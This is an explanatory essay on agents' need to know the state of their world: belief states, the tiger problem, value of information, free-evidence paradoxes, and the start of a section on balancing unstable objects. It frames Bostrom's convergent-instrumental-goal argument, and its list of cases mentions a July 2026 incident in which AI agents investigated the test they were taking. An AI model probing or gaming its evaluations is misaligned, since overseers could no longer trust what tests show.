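# Why agents need to know the state of their world, and what that knowledge costs

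## What it means for an agent to know the state of its world

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. People, animals, robots and some computer programs all count. Few agents can see everything that matters to their goals, so they have to gather information, draw conclusions from it, remember the results, and check again when the world may have changed. All of this uses resources, and researchers in control engineering, operations research and AI have long asked how much an agent needs to know and what resources that knowledge requires. A newer question is whether agents with very different goals would all end up seeking information. In this work, an agent "knows" something if it holds the information in a form that its actions can depend on. Knowing in this sense doesn't imply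 consciousness.

A courier is standing outside a block of flats at twenty to four, with a parcel that needs a signature on the third floor. The *state* is everything about the world at that moment that affects what happens next, including where her van is, whether anyone is in the flat, whether the lift works, and how the traffic is building up behind her. She can see very little of it. She has only *observations*, such as a lit window or silence after the bell, which are partial and noisy signs of the state. The *dynamics* are the rules by which a state and an action lead to the next state. If she rings and someone is in, they usually come to the door, and if she waits ten minutes, school traffic closes the road. Her *policy* is the rule for choosing what to do given what she has observed, such as ringing twice, leaving a card or driving on. She may follow it without ever having put it into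 words. Her *horizon* is how far ahead her goal or plan reaches, which here is the end of her shift.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the same arrangement in symbols. p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and the action a, and p(o | s) is the probability of each observation o in state s. The policy picks an action using the task and the history of past observations and actions, but not s itself.

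So the agent has to guess at s, and a careful agent does this by assigning probabilities to the possible present states, given all that it has observed and done. These probabilities make up its *belief state*. Suppose that nine customers in ten are in when the courier calls, and that a person at home answers the first ring four times out of five. Out of 100 customers, 90 are in, but 18 of those don't answer the first ring, and the other 10 are out. After one unanswered ring, the chance that someone is in is therefore 18 out of 28, or about 64%, so it is worth ringing again. After a second unanswered ring, the same calculation gives about 26%, although the true figure is probably higher because someone in the shower will miss both rings.

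*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains why an agent generally needs to consider how uncertain it is as well as which state is most likely. If it is lost, for example, its best action may be to ask for directions. A courier who is 51% sure that a flat is empty and one who is 99% sure both consider "empty" the most likely state, but only the first should consider phoning to check.

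The last term, *world model*, is the hardest to define. Here it means whatever in an agent lets it predict the results of its actions, whether stored explicitly or implicit in the agent's behavior. The courier's world model is part street map and part habit. Zhu remarks that researchers have applied the phrase to systems ranging from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can implicitly contain a model of the world. Zhu's own definition is broader than the one here because it also includes representations of the world's structure and current state.

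### How the world works and how it stands now

"She knows her round" can mean that she knows how the round works, such as which streets jam, how long the lifts take, and who is usually out on Thursdays. This is knowledge of the dynamics, which she learned once and revises slowly. It can also mean that she knows how things stand this afternoon. This is knowledge of the state, and some of it goes out of date within minutes.

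She can know one without the other. After three weeks' leave, she still knows the dynamics but no longer knows the state. A new colleague on his first morning may have an app that shows him every van, every parcel and every customer who has just confirmed being at home, but not know that the customer at number 12 leaves for work at two, or that the short cut past the school only saves time before three.

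Kaelbling and colleagues open their paper with a robot in the same position as the courier back from leave. It has a map of a large office building but does not know where in the building it is. Its wheels sometimes overshoot, and its sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for an L-junction. It may be nearly certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, and a single best guess with a margin of error cannot express that kind of uncertainty.

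A smaller example of theirs shows how knowledge of the dynamics helps to recover the state. Four squares lie in a row, and the third is the goal. The other three look identical. When the robot tries to step east it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west, and at either end of the row it stays put if there is nowhere to go. It begins with equal belief in squares one, two and four. It steps east and does not see the goal. To update, it adds up, for each square, all the ways of having arrived there, discards whatever the observation rules out, and rescales the rest to sum to one:

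new belief in s′ = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s, divided by the total over all s′

The result is a 10% probability for square one and 45% each for squares two and four. After the robot takes another step east and still doesn't see the goal, the probability of square four rises to about 74%. These three squares look the same to the robot. It became fairly confident of its location by combining its earlier beliefs with its knowledge of how its steps tend to turn out.

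Zhu sorts the older engineering disciplines by the same distinction, asking of each problem whether the agent can observe the state and whether it knows the dynamics. If both are true, only planning remains, which is the problem classical control addresses. An agent that knows the dynamics but cannot see the state must estimate it from a stream of observations, as the robot does, which is called filtering. An agent that doesn't know the dynamics must either learn them from data, which engineers call system identification, or learn a good policy by trial and error, which is reinforcement learning. Zhu adds that even an agent that sees the whole state can have good reason to remember the past, because past changes are its evidence about the dynamics.

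The line between knowing how the world works and knowing its current state is a little blurry, as Japanese delivery figures show. MLIT's *宅配便の再配達率は８.５%と大幅に低下* (2020), a notice from Japan's transport ministry, reports that 16.0% of parcels in its sample needed redelivery in April 2019 but only 8.5% did in April 2020, presumably because the pandemic was keeping people at home. In 2019 cities had the highest rate, at 18.0% against 12.4% in rural areas, but a year later their rate was 8.2%, below the rural rate of 10.1%. A courier who had learned that deliveries fail more often in cities than in rural areas would by then have been wrong. She would have thought of this as a fact about how the world works, when it was part of the world's current state that changes slowly. She can treat people's habits as fixed over a single shift, but not over several years.

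### The claim, and how it could fail

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal, as the courier wants fuel in order to deliver parcels. A *convergent instrumental goal* is one that would serve a wide range of different final goals. Fuel, for example, is useful to almost anyone with a van, whatever they are carrying. The claim examined here is that knowledge is also a convergent instrumental goal. Its best-known form is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement that agents will value information. The claim has three steps.

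1. Reaching a goal requires knowledge of the state of the world.
2. That knowledge costs data, compute and memory.
3. So agents with very different goals have a reason to seek information, and to seek the means of gathering, processing and storing it.

Some goals need far less knowledge than they seem to. MLIT's *令和７年４月の宅配便の再配達率は約 8.4％* (2025) describes the ministry's promotion of parcel boxes and doorstep drop-off as a way to reduce redelivery. A courier who may leave a parcel in a box no longer has to know whether anyone is home.

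Stored responses can also stand in for knowledge of the present. The forum post *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* discusses when they are enough. An agent that is just a long table of situations and suitable actions does well as long as each new situation is close enough to one in the table for the same action to work. But memory and training data are finite, so in a varied enough world the nearest entry will often be too far away, and the agent then has to work out what situation it is in. This reasoning is plausible, but it depends on a measure of how similar two situations are, and the post does not settle which measure would work. The argument therefore gives better support for the claim that stored responses stop being enough at some level of variety than for any estimate of what that level is.

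An agent can also learn about its world without extra effort. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that provide information, because in general every action does both. Their robot may find out that a corridor is a dead end by crashing into the wall. The courier learns that a road is closed by driving down it on her way to a customer. When an agent gains knowledge as a by-product like this, it has no separate reason to look for it.

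Even if goals require the knowledge and getting it takes resources, the conclusion doesn't yet follow. A phone call is worth making only if the expected gain from deciding with the answer, called the *value of information*, outweighs the resources the call uses. When knowledge takes a lot of resources to get, an agent has a reason to want more sensors and computers, but an equally good reason to remain ignorant. An agent might also be unable to act on a reason it has, or not know that it has one. The courier might have no phone, or might never have found out that phoning helps. The value of information also depends on how long the agent will be able to use it, so at the last door of her last shift, nothing the courier could learn about the round is worth a minute of her time.

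### What the knowledge costs

*Data gathering* covers sensors, questions, time, and the risks an agent takes to find something out. An agent can also lose by not knowing, and avoiding that loss is what makes data gathering worthwhile. For example, Japanese carriers handle about five billion parcels a year, and about 8.3% of parcels needed redelivery in October 2025, according to MLIT's *令和７年 10月の宅配便の再配達率は約 8.3％* (2025). At that rate, more than 400 million parcels a year would need another trip.

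The simplest remedy is to ask customers whether they will be home. In the delivery records behind *Data models for service failure prediction in supply-chain networks* (2018), "customer not at home" failures depended heavily on confirmation calls, and the paper suggests scheduling more calls when one goes unanswered. Because calls take time, Pan, Giannikas and colleagues (2017), in *Using customer-related data to enhance e-grocery home delivery*, tried to do without them. They estimated from a household's electricity use how likely the customer was to be out at a given hour, then planned van routes around those estimates. They used a public set of Irish smart-meter readings covering 4,225 homes over a year and a half. In computational experiments, the method cut travel by 3 to 20% and could in theory raise the success rate of first deliveries by roughly 18 to 26%, but the routes were not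 tested with real vans. The results also leave out the effort of obtaining readings from households, which may not want to share a record of when nobody is home.

Sometimes observing the world costs as much as acting on it. *Long-Term Optimal Delivery Planning for Replacing the Liquefied Petroleum Gas Cylinder* (2021) notes that a supplier of bottled gas must drive out and read the meter to learn how much a customer has left, unless the customer has a smart meter. About a third of the customers in the study had none. The study leaves for future work which customers should get smart meters first, which is a decision about where to spend money on information. Learning the dynamics can be even more expensive. Zhu describes trial and error in the physical world as expensive, slow and potentially unsafe, and often there is no way to restore the original conditions and try again.

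*Compute* is the work of updating beliefs and predicting what will follow. It grows very quickly with the horizon, because a full plan must include an action for each thing the agent might observe. If the courier has two possible actions and two possible observations at every step, she has two possible plans for one step, eight for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four, and more than two billion for five. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent can usually discard many of these plans, since no belief would make them the best choice, but the problem remains hard even so. Exact planning over belief states is PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon, according to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which means that no known method keeps the running time manageable as the problem grows. For an infinite horizon it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

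Real agents therefore approximate, and the approximation can change what information they seek. One method, QMDP, reduces computation by assuming that the world will be fully visible after the current step, which removes the agent's reason to seek information. A courier who reasoned this way would see no point in phoning ahead, because she would expect everything to become clear after her next step anyway.

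*Memory* is what an agent must keep between decisions. An agent without memory has to do the same thing wherever things look the same, and Kaelbling and colleagues note that such agents tend to get caught in loops. For example, a courier who forgot each time she rang a doorbell would keep ringing it when nobody answered. An agent could keep a full record of the past, but that record would never stop growing. *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* explains that a belief state holds everything in the record that is useful for choosing an action, so the agent can discard the record itself.

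A belief state can still be very large. If a hundred customers may each be in or out, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, a 31-digit number, and a complete belief state assigns a probability to each. If the customers come and go independently of one another, a hundred probabilities are enough. The courier would be wise to assume this independence, although the assumption will be badly wrong on a public holiday, when the customers all go out together.

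An agent can often do one of these kinds of work in place of another. It can plan afresh at every step, which takes compute each time, or it can do the work beforehand in training and store the result as a policy that gives an action immediately. Either way, some work continues, at least where the state keeps changing. Couriers who collect parcels for the Chinese logistics company Cainiao have this problem because customers can place orders at any time, and each order may upset the planned route. *A Survey on Service Route and Time Prediction in Instant Delivery* (2023) describes how the company's software now sorts a courier's pending orders by the route the courier will probably take, whereas couriers previously had to search the whole list themselves.

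### The nine cases

The courier is a convenient illustration and proves little about agents in general. Nine cases put the claim to harder tests.

- The tiger problem, a puzzle with two doors and a tiger behind one of them, tests when an agent should pay for a clue before it acts.
- Balancing an unstable object tests whether control needs some minimum of information, however good the controller.
- A bacterium and the robots of the engineer Rodney Brooks test how far an agent can get while storing almost nothing.
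- The world-model theorem tests whether an agent could be competent at many different goals without having learned how its world works.
- Weather forecasting tests what it costs to keep a running estimate of a state as large as the atmosphere.
- Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending business for months, tests whether an agent can keep its picture of the world current over a long horizon.
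- ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions, tests how an agent finds out dynamics that nobody has told it.
- Bostrom's argument tests whether the step from "useful for this goal" to "useful for most goals" holds up, and for which agents.
- An incident of July 2026, in which AI agents investigated the test they were taking, tests whether information-seeking of this kind turns up in real systems.

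## When to look before acting: the tiger problem

An agent stands in front of two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward, and both arrangements are equally likely. The agent gains 10 points if it opens the door with the reward and loses 100 if it opens the door with the tiger. It may also listen before opening a door. Listening loses it 1 point and indicates the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time. Kaelbling and colleagues use this puzzle to illustrate their theory of planning under partial observation. It is about the smallest problem in which an agent has to decide how much it needs to know, since it contains one hidden fact, one way to learn about it, and a fixed penalty for doing so.

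### From a sound to a belief

Before the agent has heard anything, its belief state is 50% for each door. Suppose it then hears the tiger on the left. Bayes' rule takes all the ways in which the agent could have heard "left" and asks in what share of them the tiger really is on the left:

P(tiger left | heard left) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

The robot in the row of four squares used the same update, except that its steps also changed the state, whereas listening doesn't move the tiger.

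Repeated updates are easier to calculate with odds, the probability of one possibility divided by the probability of the other. Each report of "left" multiplies the odds on left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and each report of "right" divides them by the same number. Opposite reports cancel, so the agent needs to remember only the *lead*, which is how many more reports have favored one door than the other. Seven reports of "left" and five of "right" leave it with the same belief as two of "left" and none of "right". A lead of n gives odds of 5.67ⁿ to 1, so the agent is 85% confident with a lead of one, 97.0% with two, 99.5% with three and 99.9% with four.

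These percentages are accurate only if the agent knows how reliable its hearing is. If it thinks it hears correctly 85% of the time but the true figure is 65%, then with a lead of three it will believe it is 99.5% likely to be right when the real chance is 86.5%. Opening a door would then lose almost 5 points on average. The percentages also assume that errors are independent. If an echo makes a tiger on the right sound as though it were on the left, it will do so every time, so listening again adds no information.

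### How long to listen

Take the simplest version, in which the game ends when the agent opens a door and a point later is worth as much as a point now. If the agent is confident to degree p that a door is safe, opening it is worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

At p = 0.5 this is −45. It reaches zero at p = 100/110, or about 0.909, so it is still negative after a single report, which gives p = 0.85.

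Suppose the agent listens until one door leads by n reports, then opens the other. Its confidence p when it opens the door depends only on n, but the number of reports it needs varies. Each report adds an average of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 to the lead of the door hiding the tiger. When the agent stops, that lead is n with probability p and −n with probability 1 − p, which averages n(2p − 1). The expected number of reports is therefore n(2p − 1)/0.7. For n = 3, that is 3 × 0.989/0.7, or 4.24.

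| Lead at which the agent opens | Confidence | Value of opening | Expected cost of listening | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (opens at once) | 50% | −45.00 | 0 | −45.00 |
| 1 | 85.0% | −6.50 | 1.00 | −7.50 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.68 | 2.68 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.40 | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 9.89 | 5.70 | 4.19 |

The agent does best to open a door at a lead of three. Opening is then worth 9.40 on average, and perfect information could raise that only to 10, a gain of 0.60, while even one more report subtracts 1. At a lead of two, opening is worth 6.68 on average, but waiting for a lead of three is worth 7.84, after subtracting for the extra reports.

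Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in a 1961 book on statistical decisions, and the engineer Ronald Howard, in a 1966 paper, developed general ways to calculate the value of information. An agent that knew where the tiger was would get 10 instead of an expected −45, so perfect information is worth 55. One report raises the expected result from −45 to −6.5, so it is worth 38.5, far more than the 1 deducted for it.

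The second report is worth nothing if the agent must open a door right after hearing it. Suppose the agent has a lead of one. If the next report agrees with the lead, the agent opens the door it already favored. If the report disagrees, the agent is back at 50% and may as well open that door anyway. Yet an agent with a lead of one should keep listening if it can, because several further reports together may change its mind. An agent that valued information one report at a time would open a door after the first report and average −7.5 instead of 5.16. This is one reason Kaelbling and colleagues describe good behavior in such problems as resting on something like a value-of-information calculation, "only more complex".

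The value of a report also depends on what else the agent could do. If it can walk away from both doors for zero points, the first report, previously worth 38.5 points, is worth nothing on its own, because an agent that is 85% confident still does better by leaving than by opening a door. The best plan is still to listen until the reports favoring one door outnumber those favoring the other by three, which earns an average of 5.16 points. If the agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, the best listening rule loses about 9.8 points on average, so the agent should leave without listening.

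Kaelbling and colleagues study a repeated version of the problem. After each opening, the tiger moves at random behind one of the doors, the agent starts again at 50%, and later points count for slightly less. In this version the agent should open a door at a lead of two, probably because each report also delays the next reward. A rough check with undiscounted averages supports this. If the step in which the agent opens the door is counted, opening at a lead of two earns 3.99 points in 3.68 steps, or 1.08 a step, while waiting for a lead of three earns 5.16 points in 5.24 steps, or 0.98 a step. They also find that the agent needs a lead of five when its hearing is right only 65% of the time.

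The best action also depends on how many steps remain. With exactly two steps left in the repeated game, the agent does at least as well to listen first and open a door at the end, however sure it already is. If it opened a door first, it would not know where the tiger was for the last step, and the best it could do then is listen and lose a point.

### A tiger that moves

So far the tiger has stayed put until a door opened. Suppose instead that the agent has built up its lead of three, and the tiger then begins to change doors with probability 0.1 at each step. If the agent spends one step without listening, its confidence p becomes

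0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

The first term is the probability that the tiger was where the agent thought and stayed there, and the second is the probability that it was behind the other door and crossed over. Confidence falls from 0.995 to 0.896, which is below the break-even point of 0.909, and the expected value of opening the door falls from 9.40 points to about −1.5. This happens even though the agent has forgotten nothing and made no mistake, because its knowledge was about where the tiger was one step ago.

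Each further idle step removes another fifth of the distance between the agent's belief and 50%. The agent can repair its belief by listening again. One report that agrees with the belief brings it from 0.896 back to 0.98, so in this case the repair takes fewer reports than building the belief did. But the repaired belief also decays, so an agent that needs to be ready to open the door at any time has to keep listening.

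Frequent listening has a limit as well. If the tiger may move before every report, then even an endless run of reports for the same door never takes the agent above 97.7% confidence, because each new movement undoes part of what the last report achieved. If the tiger may also move between the last report and the opening of the door, the ceiling at the moment of opening is 88.1%. That is below break-even, so an agent that reacts one step late can never expect to gain by opening, however long it listens. (Control engineers have worked out how much information per second is enough to keep up with certain unstable systems.)

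If the tiger can move, the agent also can no longer summarize the reports by how far one side leads. With a tiger that stays put, "left, left, right" and "right, left, left" both give left a lead of one and leave the agent 85% confident in left. When the tiger may move before each report, recent reports count for more, so the first sequence leaves the agent 52% confident in left and the second leaves it 89% confident. The agent can still keep everything it needs in one number, but that number must be the probability itself, and the agent must update it at every step, even when it hears nothing.

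### What it takes to store and use a belief

The original tiger problem needs hardly any memory. In the repeated game, the agent can replace its belief state with a counter that runs from −2 to 2, listening at the three middle values and opening a door at either end. Kaelbling and colleagues call such a device a plan graph. The agent only tracks its current point in the graph, and each report moves it to another. They stress that nobody knows how to bound the size of the best plan graph from the size of the problem. Making the agent's hearing worse, for example, adds no states, actions or possible observations, but the agent then needs more memory because the counter has to run from −5 to 5.

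A full belief state over many facts, like the one over the courier's hundred customers, needs far more memory. With 30 yes-or-no facts, it has 2³⁰ entries, about 1.07 billion, which take up 8.6 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. Ten more facts multiply that by 1,024, to 8.8 terabytes, and even a small house contains more than 40 things an agent might care about.

One remedy is to *factor* the belief, which means storing small pieces from which the agent can compute the rest. The extreme case is the courier's assumption that her customers come and go independently, which lets her store 30 facts as 30 numbers, or 240 bytes. A Bayes net assumes less. For each fact, it records which other facts that fact directly depends on, and stores a probability for each combination of their truth values. If no fact depends directly on more than three others, 30 facts need at most 30 × 2³ = 240 numbers. But beliefs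 tend not to stay factored. Two facts may start out independent, but once the agent learns that at least one of them is true, evidence against either becomes evidence for the other. Over time, such dependencies can spread until nearly everything depends on everything else, and the agent then has to ignore some of them and accept an error.

Another remedy is sampling. The agent keeps, say, 10,000 complete guesses at the state, which takes less than 40 kilobytes for 30 facts. At each step it uses the dynamics to move every guess forward, gives more weight to those that fit the new observation, and draws 10,000 new ones from them in proportion to the weights. It estimates the probability that something is true as the share of guesses in which it is true. For a probability near one half, the typical error is about half a percentage point.

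This works less well for rare possibilities. If an agent tracks the tiger with only 100 guesses, and the true chance that the tiger is behind the door the agent is about to open is 0.5%, then more likely than not, none of the guesses will put the tiger there. The agent will then treat that door as perfectly safe. If the tiger never moves, no later report can correct this, because no guess is left that puts the tiger behind that door. The agent can reserve some guesses for unlikely but dangerous states, but only if it knows beforehand which states those are.

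Even a compact belief doesn't make planning easy. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's classic paper, *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), compares agents that see the whole state, part of it or none of it. For an agent that sees everything, the time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For an agent that never observes anything, the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a quick way to find one. With partial observation, the problem is PSPACE-complete, a level that computer scientists believe to be harder still. Planning is simpler for a blind agent than for one with partial sight because a blind agent's plan is a single list of actions that, unlike the courier's plan, never branches.

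Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, most likely, even unlimited computation beforehand cannot make an agent act optimally in general if each later decision may use only polynomial time and memory. This result depends on a widely believed but unproven assumption about complexity classes. Training in advance can still produce good behavior, and in easy problems it can produce optimal behavior.

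Mundhenk and colleagues (2000) proved in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* that, for some very concise descriptions of a system, computing the best policy takes more than polynomial time. A factored description therefore saves memory but not necessarily compute. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best small policy falls into a class of problems thought to be easier than PSPACE, but it is still impractical for large problems.

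All of these results concern the worst case, so a particular problem in a hard class can still be easy. The tiger problem belongs to the class that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved hard, but its solution is simple enough for a child to carry out by counting on the fingers of one hand.

### Why free information doesn't hurt

In the tiger problem, the agent stops listening only because listening carries a penalty. The statistician I. J. Good proved in a 1967 note that, in general, an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by making an observation before choosing, as long as the observation carries no penalty.

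To prove it, write u(a, s) for the utility of action a in state s, and P(s, e) for the probability that the state is s and the agent observes e. An agent that chooses now has to pick one action for all possible observations:

choosing now = max over a of [ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) u(a, s) ]

An agent that looks first can pick a different action after each observation:

looking first = Σₑ [ max over a of Σₛ P(s, e) u(a, s) ]

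The two values differ only in whether the agent takes the maximum before or after summing over observations. Let a* be the best action for an agent that chooses now. After any observation e, the best action given e does at least as well as a*, since a* is still available. Summing over all observations gives the result. The two values are equal only if one action is best whatever the agent observes, as for the tiger agent with a lead of one and one report to come.

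Ahmed and Salow offer an analogy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants to maximize total income can choose one tax regime for the whole United States or the best regime for each state. The second approach can't give a lower total, because the government could always pick the same regime for every state.

The guarantee holds only on average. An agent that would have opened the right door by luck may hear a false report and open the wrong one, but over all the cases it could be in, it still expects to gain more than it loses.

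Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) traces the puzzle and its solution further back. In 1931 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson imagined a card drawn from a full pack and lying face down. It has a 3 in 13 chance of being a court card (a jack, queen or king). But its back is marked, and only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. Each probability is correct given its evidence, so she asked why we should prefer the one that takes the mark into account. She answered that a person who bets on the fuller evidence can expect to gain at least as much. Frank Ramsey, whose unpublished work had influenced her, had already proved a similar result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published long after his death in 1930.

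Torsell also reports Good's reply to an objection from Ayer, who had asked why people should use all the evidence they already have. Good had shown only that they should gather more. He answered that existing evidence is like a record, and that consulting a record is an observation. The same proof then implies that an agent should consult its records as long as doing so takes almost no time or effort. Searching a very large memory can take more than that, and then it may be right for the agent to act without looking up something it has stored.

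The theorem also holds when the evidence is uncertain. Good assumed that the agent learns something for certain, such as "I heard the tiger on the left". Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to agents whose observations only shift their probabilities, as when someone glimpses a cloth by candlelight and becomes fairly sure that it is green.

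### When one source is better than another

Good's theorem compares some information with none, but an agent usually has to choose between sources. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell found that source A is at least as valuable as source B, for every expected-utility maximizer in every decision, if and only if someone could produce B's reports by randomly scrambling A's, without looking at the world again. Statisticians call this scrambling *garbling*.

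In the tiger problem, randomly reversing two in every seven reports from hearing that is right 85% of the time produces reports that are right 0.85 × 5/7 + 0.15 × 2/7 = 65% of the time. Hearing at 65% is therefore a garbled version of hearing at 85%, and no agent should prefer it when both carry the same penalty, whatever its goal. The same reasoning gives one direction of Blackwell's theorem. An agent with the better source can garble its reports to reproduce the worse one, so it can do anything that an agent with the worse source can do. The other direction, that a source at least as good as another for every decision can always be garbled to produce the other, is harder to prove. Good's theorem for observations that carry no penalty is a special case of Blackwell's, since a source that always gives the same report is a garbled version of any other source.

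Many pairs of sources have no such ranking. Suppose the agent can look once through a camera instead of listening once. The camera flashes half the time when the tiger is on the left and never when it is on the right. A flash therefore proves that the tiger is on the left, which no single sound can do. But scrambling the camera's signals cannot produce reports that are right 85% of the time whichever door the tiger is behind, so neither source is a garbled version of the other.

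The better choice depends on whether the agent must open a door afterward. If it must, the sound is better, averaging −6.5 points against −17.5 for the camera. The camera flashes in a quarter of cases, and the agent then gets 10 points. In the rest, the agent is only two-thirds sure that the left door is safe, and opening that door yields −26.7 on average. If the agent may walk away, the camera is better. It still yields 10 points a quarter of the time, or 2.5 on average, while a single sound never makes the agent confident enough to open a door and so gains it nothing.

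So agents with different goals, or with the same goal but different options, can all value information and still want different information. They are guaranteed to agree on which of two sources is better only when one is a garbled version of the other. The theorems alone therefore give limited support to a prediction about what AI systems will seek, which is a step in Bostrom's argument.

### When an agent should decline to look

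**The information has a cost.** This is the usual exception, and the tiger agent with a lead of three is an example. The cost need not be money or time. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can first read a free summary that names the murderer. She would enjoy the novel more, but only if she doesn't know how it ends, so she is right to refuse the summary. Good's proof assumes that knowing the answer doesn't change the value of any action in any state, but here it makes the novel less enjoyable. The lost suspense can also be counted as a hidden cost, which rescues the theorem but means that an observation can be costly even when nobody charges for it.

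**Other people know that the agent has it.** Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, considered what information is worth to a whole community as well as to one member. The blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009) quotes his conclusion that a community of identical people should together pay nothing for an outsider to tell them which future is coming. In some cases they should even pay to remain ignorant, and insurance is the standard example.

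Suppose two farmers own fields on opposite banks of a river, and exactly one field will flood this season, with equal chances for each. A dry field yields 100 and a flooded one yields nothing. Both farmers dislike risk, and their utility is the square root of their income. If they agree beforehand to share the harvest, each gets 50 for certain, with a utility of √50, or about 7.07. Without an agreement, each has an even chance of 100 or nothing, for an expected utility of (10 + 0)/2 = 5.

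Now suppose a free, perfectly accurate forecast arrives before they sign. The farmer whose field will stay dry no longer wants to share, so the agreement falls through. Calculated before either farmer sees the forecast, each one's expected utility is 5, down from 7.07 with the agreement. Each would have given up to 25 of the guaranteed 50 to prevent the forecast, since √25 is also 5.

The harm comes from the other farmer's reaction. If one farmer saw the forecast in secret, she would sign when her field was going to flood and refuse when it wasn't. Her expected utility would be (7.07 + 10)/2 = 8.54, so secret information would help her, at her neighbor's expense. But if he knows that she has seen the forecast, he can infer from her willingness to sign that his field will stay dry, and he will refuse. Good's proof assumes that the same actions are available with or without the observation.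 Here the observation removes the option of signing, because the neighbor will no longer agree to it.

The benefits of public information can outweigh this harm. *The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper in economics, weighs the loss of insurance against the benefit of being able to prepare. If the warned farmer could save more than about 17 of the 100 by harvesting early, both farmers would be better off with the forecast, even with no insurance.

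**The agent cannot tell exactly what it has observed.** Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with no markings and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can narrow the hand's position to three neighboring directions. If the hand points at 53, she learns only that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she thinks the number is 67% likely to be even and pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. She loses, because 53 is odd. If the hand points at an even number, she bets on odd and also loses, so she would do better not to look.

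The example depends on her not knowing which three directions she has narrowed the hand's position down to. If she knew, she could work out that the hand must be on the middle one. Philosophers disagree about whether human perception works like this. The tiger agent avoids this problem because it can always tell a sound on the left from a sound on the right. Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that survives the example: a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely, even if it doesn't learn the answer. For example, a gambler could program a computer to place one bet if a coin is made of silver and another if it isn't, and never find out which it was.

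**The agent does not maximize expected utility.** Ahmed and Salow use an example from the economist Maurice Allais, in which a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Gamble A pays $5 million on numbers 2 to 11, and gamble B pays $1 million on numbers 1 to 11. Most people prefer A to B. Gambles C and D are the same as A and B, except that both also pay $1 million on numbers 12 to 100. D now pays $1 million whatever the number, and most people prefer it to C. No expected-utility maximizer can have both preferences, because C and D add the same prize on the same numbers to A and B.

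Suppose such a person can check for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, the gambles within each pair pay the same. If it isn't, A and C are identical, and so are B and D. If she would then take the chance of $5 million, she will end up with C in the second choice, although she now prefers D. If she would then take the million, she will end up with B in the first choice, although she now prefers A. Either way, there is a choice in which she would rather not look. She might even pay a dollar not to, and some philosophers take that as proof that her preferences are irrational. Ahmed and Salow find the argument inconclusive, since a theory that permits this kind of caution may also permit refusing free evidence.

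*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that agents whose beliefs are ranges instead of single probabilities can run into similar trouble under several plausible decision rules. Suppose an agent judges every bet by its worst case over the range. It would accept a bet on a fair coin that wins 12 on heads and loses 10 on tails, because the bet is worth 1 on average. A sealed box contains either a red ball or a blue one, and the agent has no idea how likely each is. Before betting, it can learn for free whether exactly one of the statements "the coin lands heads" and "the ball is red" is true. Either answer ties the chance of heads to the color of the ball, so that chance could now be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is a certain loss of 10, so the agent turns down a bet it would have accepted without the information.

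## How much information control requires: balancing an unstable object

When someone balances a stick upright on their palm, gravity increases any slight lean, so the hand has to keep moving to stay under the stick. Each observation soon goes out of date, as with the tiger that changes doors. For the stick, engineers can calculate how much new information the agent needs every second.

A sensor tracks the stick, and a controller moves its base. The sensor sends measurements to the controller over a channel, such as a wire, a radio link or a nerve, that carries a limited number of bits per second. The problem is to find the fewest bits per second that will keep the stick up.

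### How fast a small error grows

The simplest stick is a point mass on top of a weightless rod of length l. For a small angle θ from the vertical, gravity gives

θ″ = p²θ, where p = √(g/l) and g is 9.81 meters per second squared.

The motion has a part that shrinks as e^(−pt), which the controller can ignore, and a part that grows as e^(pt). The growing part is proportional to x = θ + θ′/p, where θ is the stick's angle and θ′ is the angle's rate of change. The controller can therefore balance the stick by tracking only x.

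For a rod of 1 meter, p is about 3.13 per second, so an error in x doubles every 0.22 seconds. For a rod of 10 centimeters, p is about 9.90 per second and an error doubles every 0.07 seconds, which makes the shorter rod harder to balance. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, remark that anyone with an extendable pointer can check this, though it may seem backward because tall objects usually topple more easily than short ones. They also show that a real stick, whose mass lies all along its length, behaves like a point mass two-thirds of the way up, so p for a real 1-meter stick is about 3.84 per second. The stick's weight hardly matters. By their calculation, a 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, although it is much more tiring to hold.

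### The data-rate theorem

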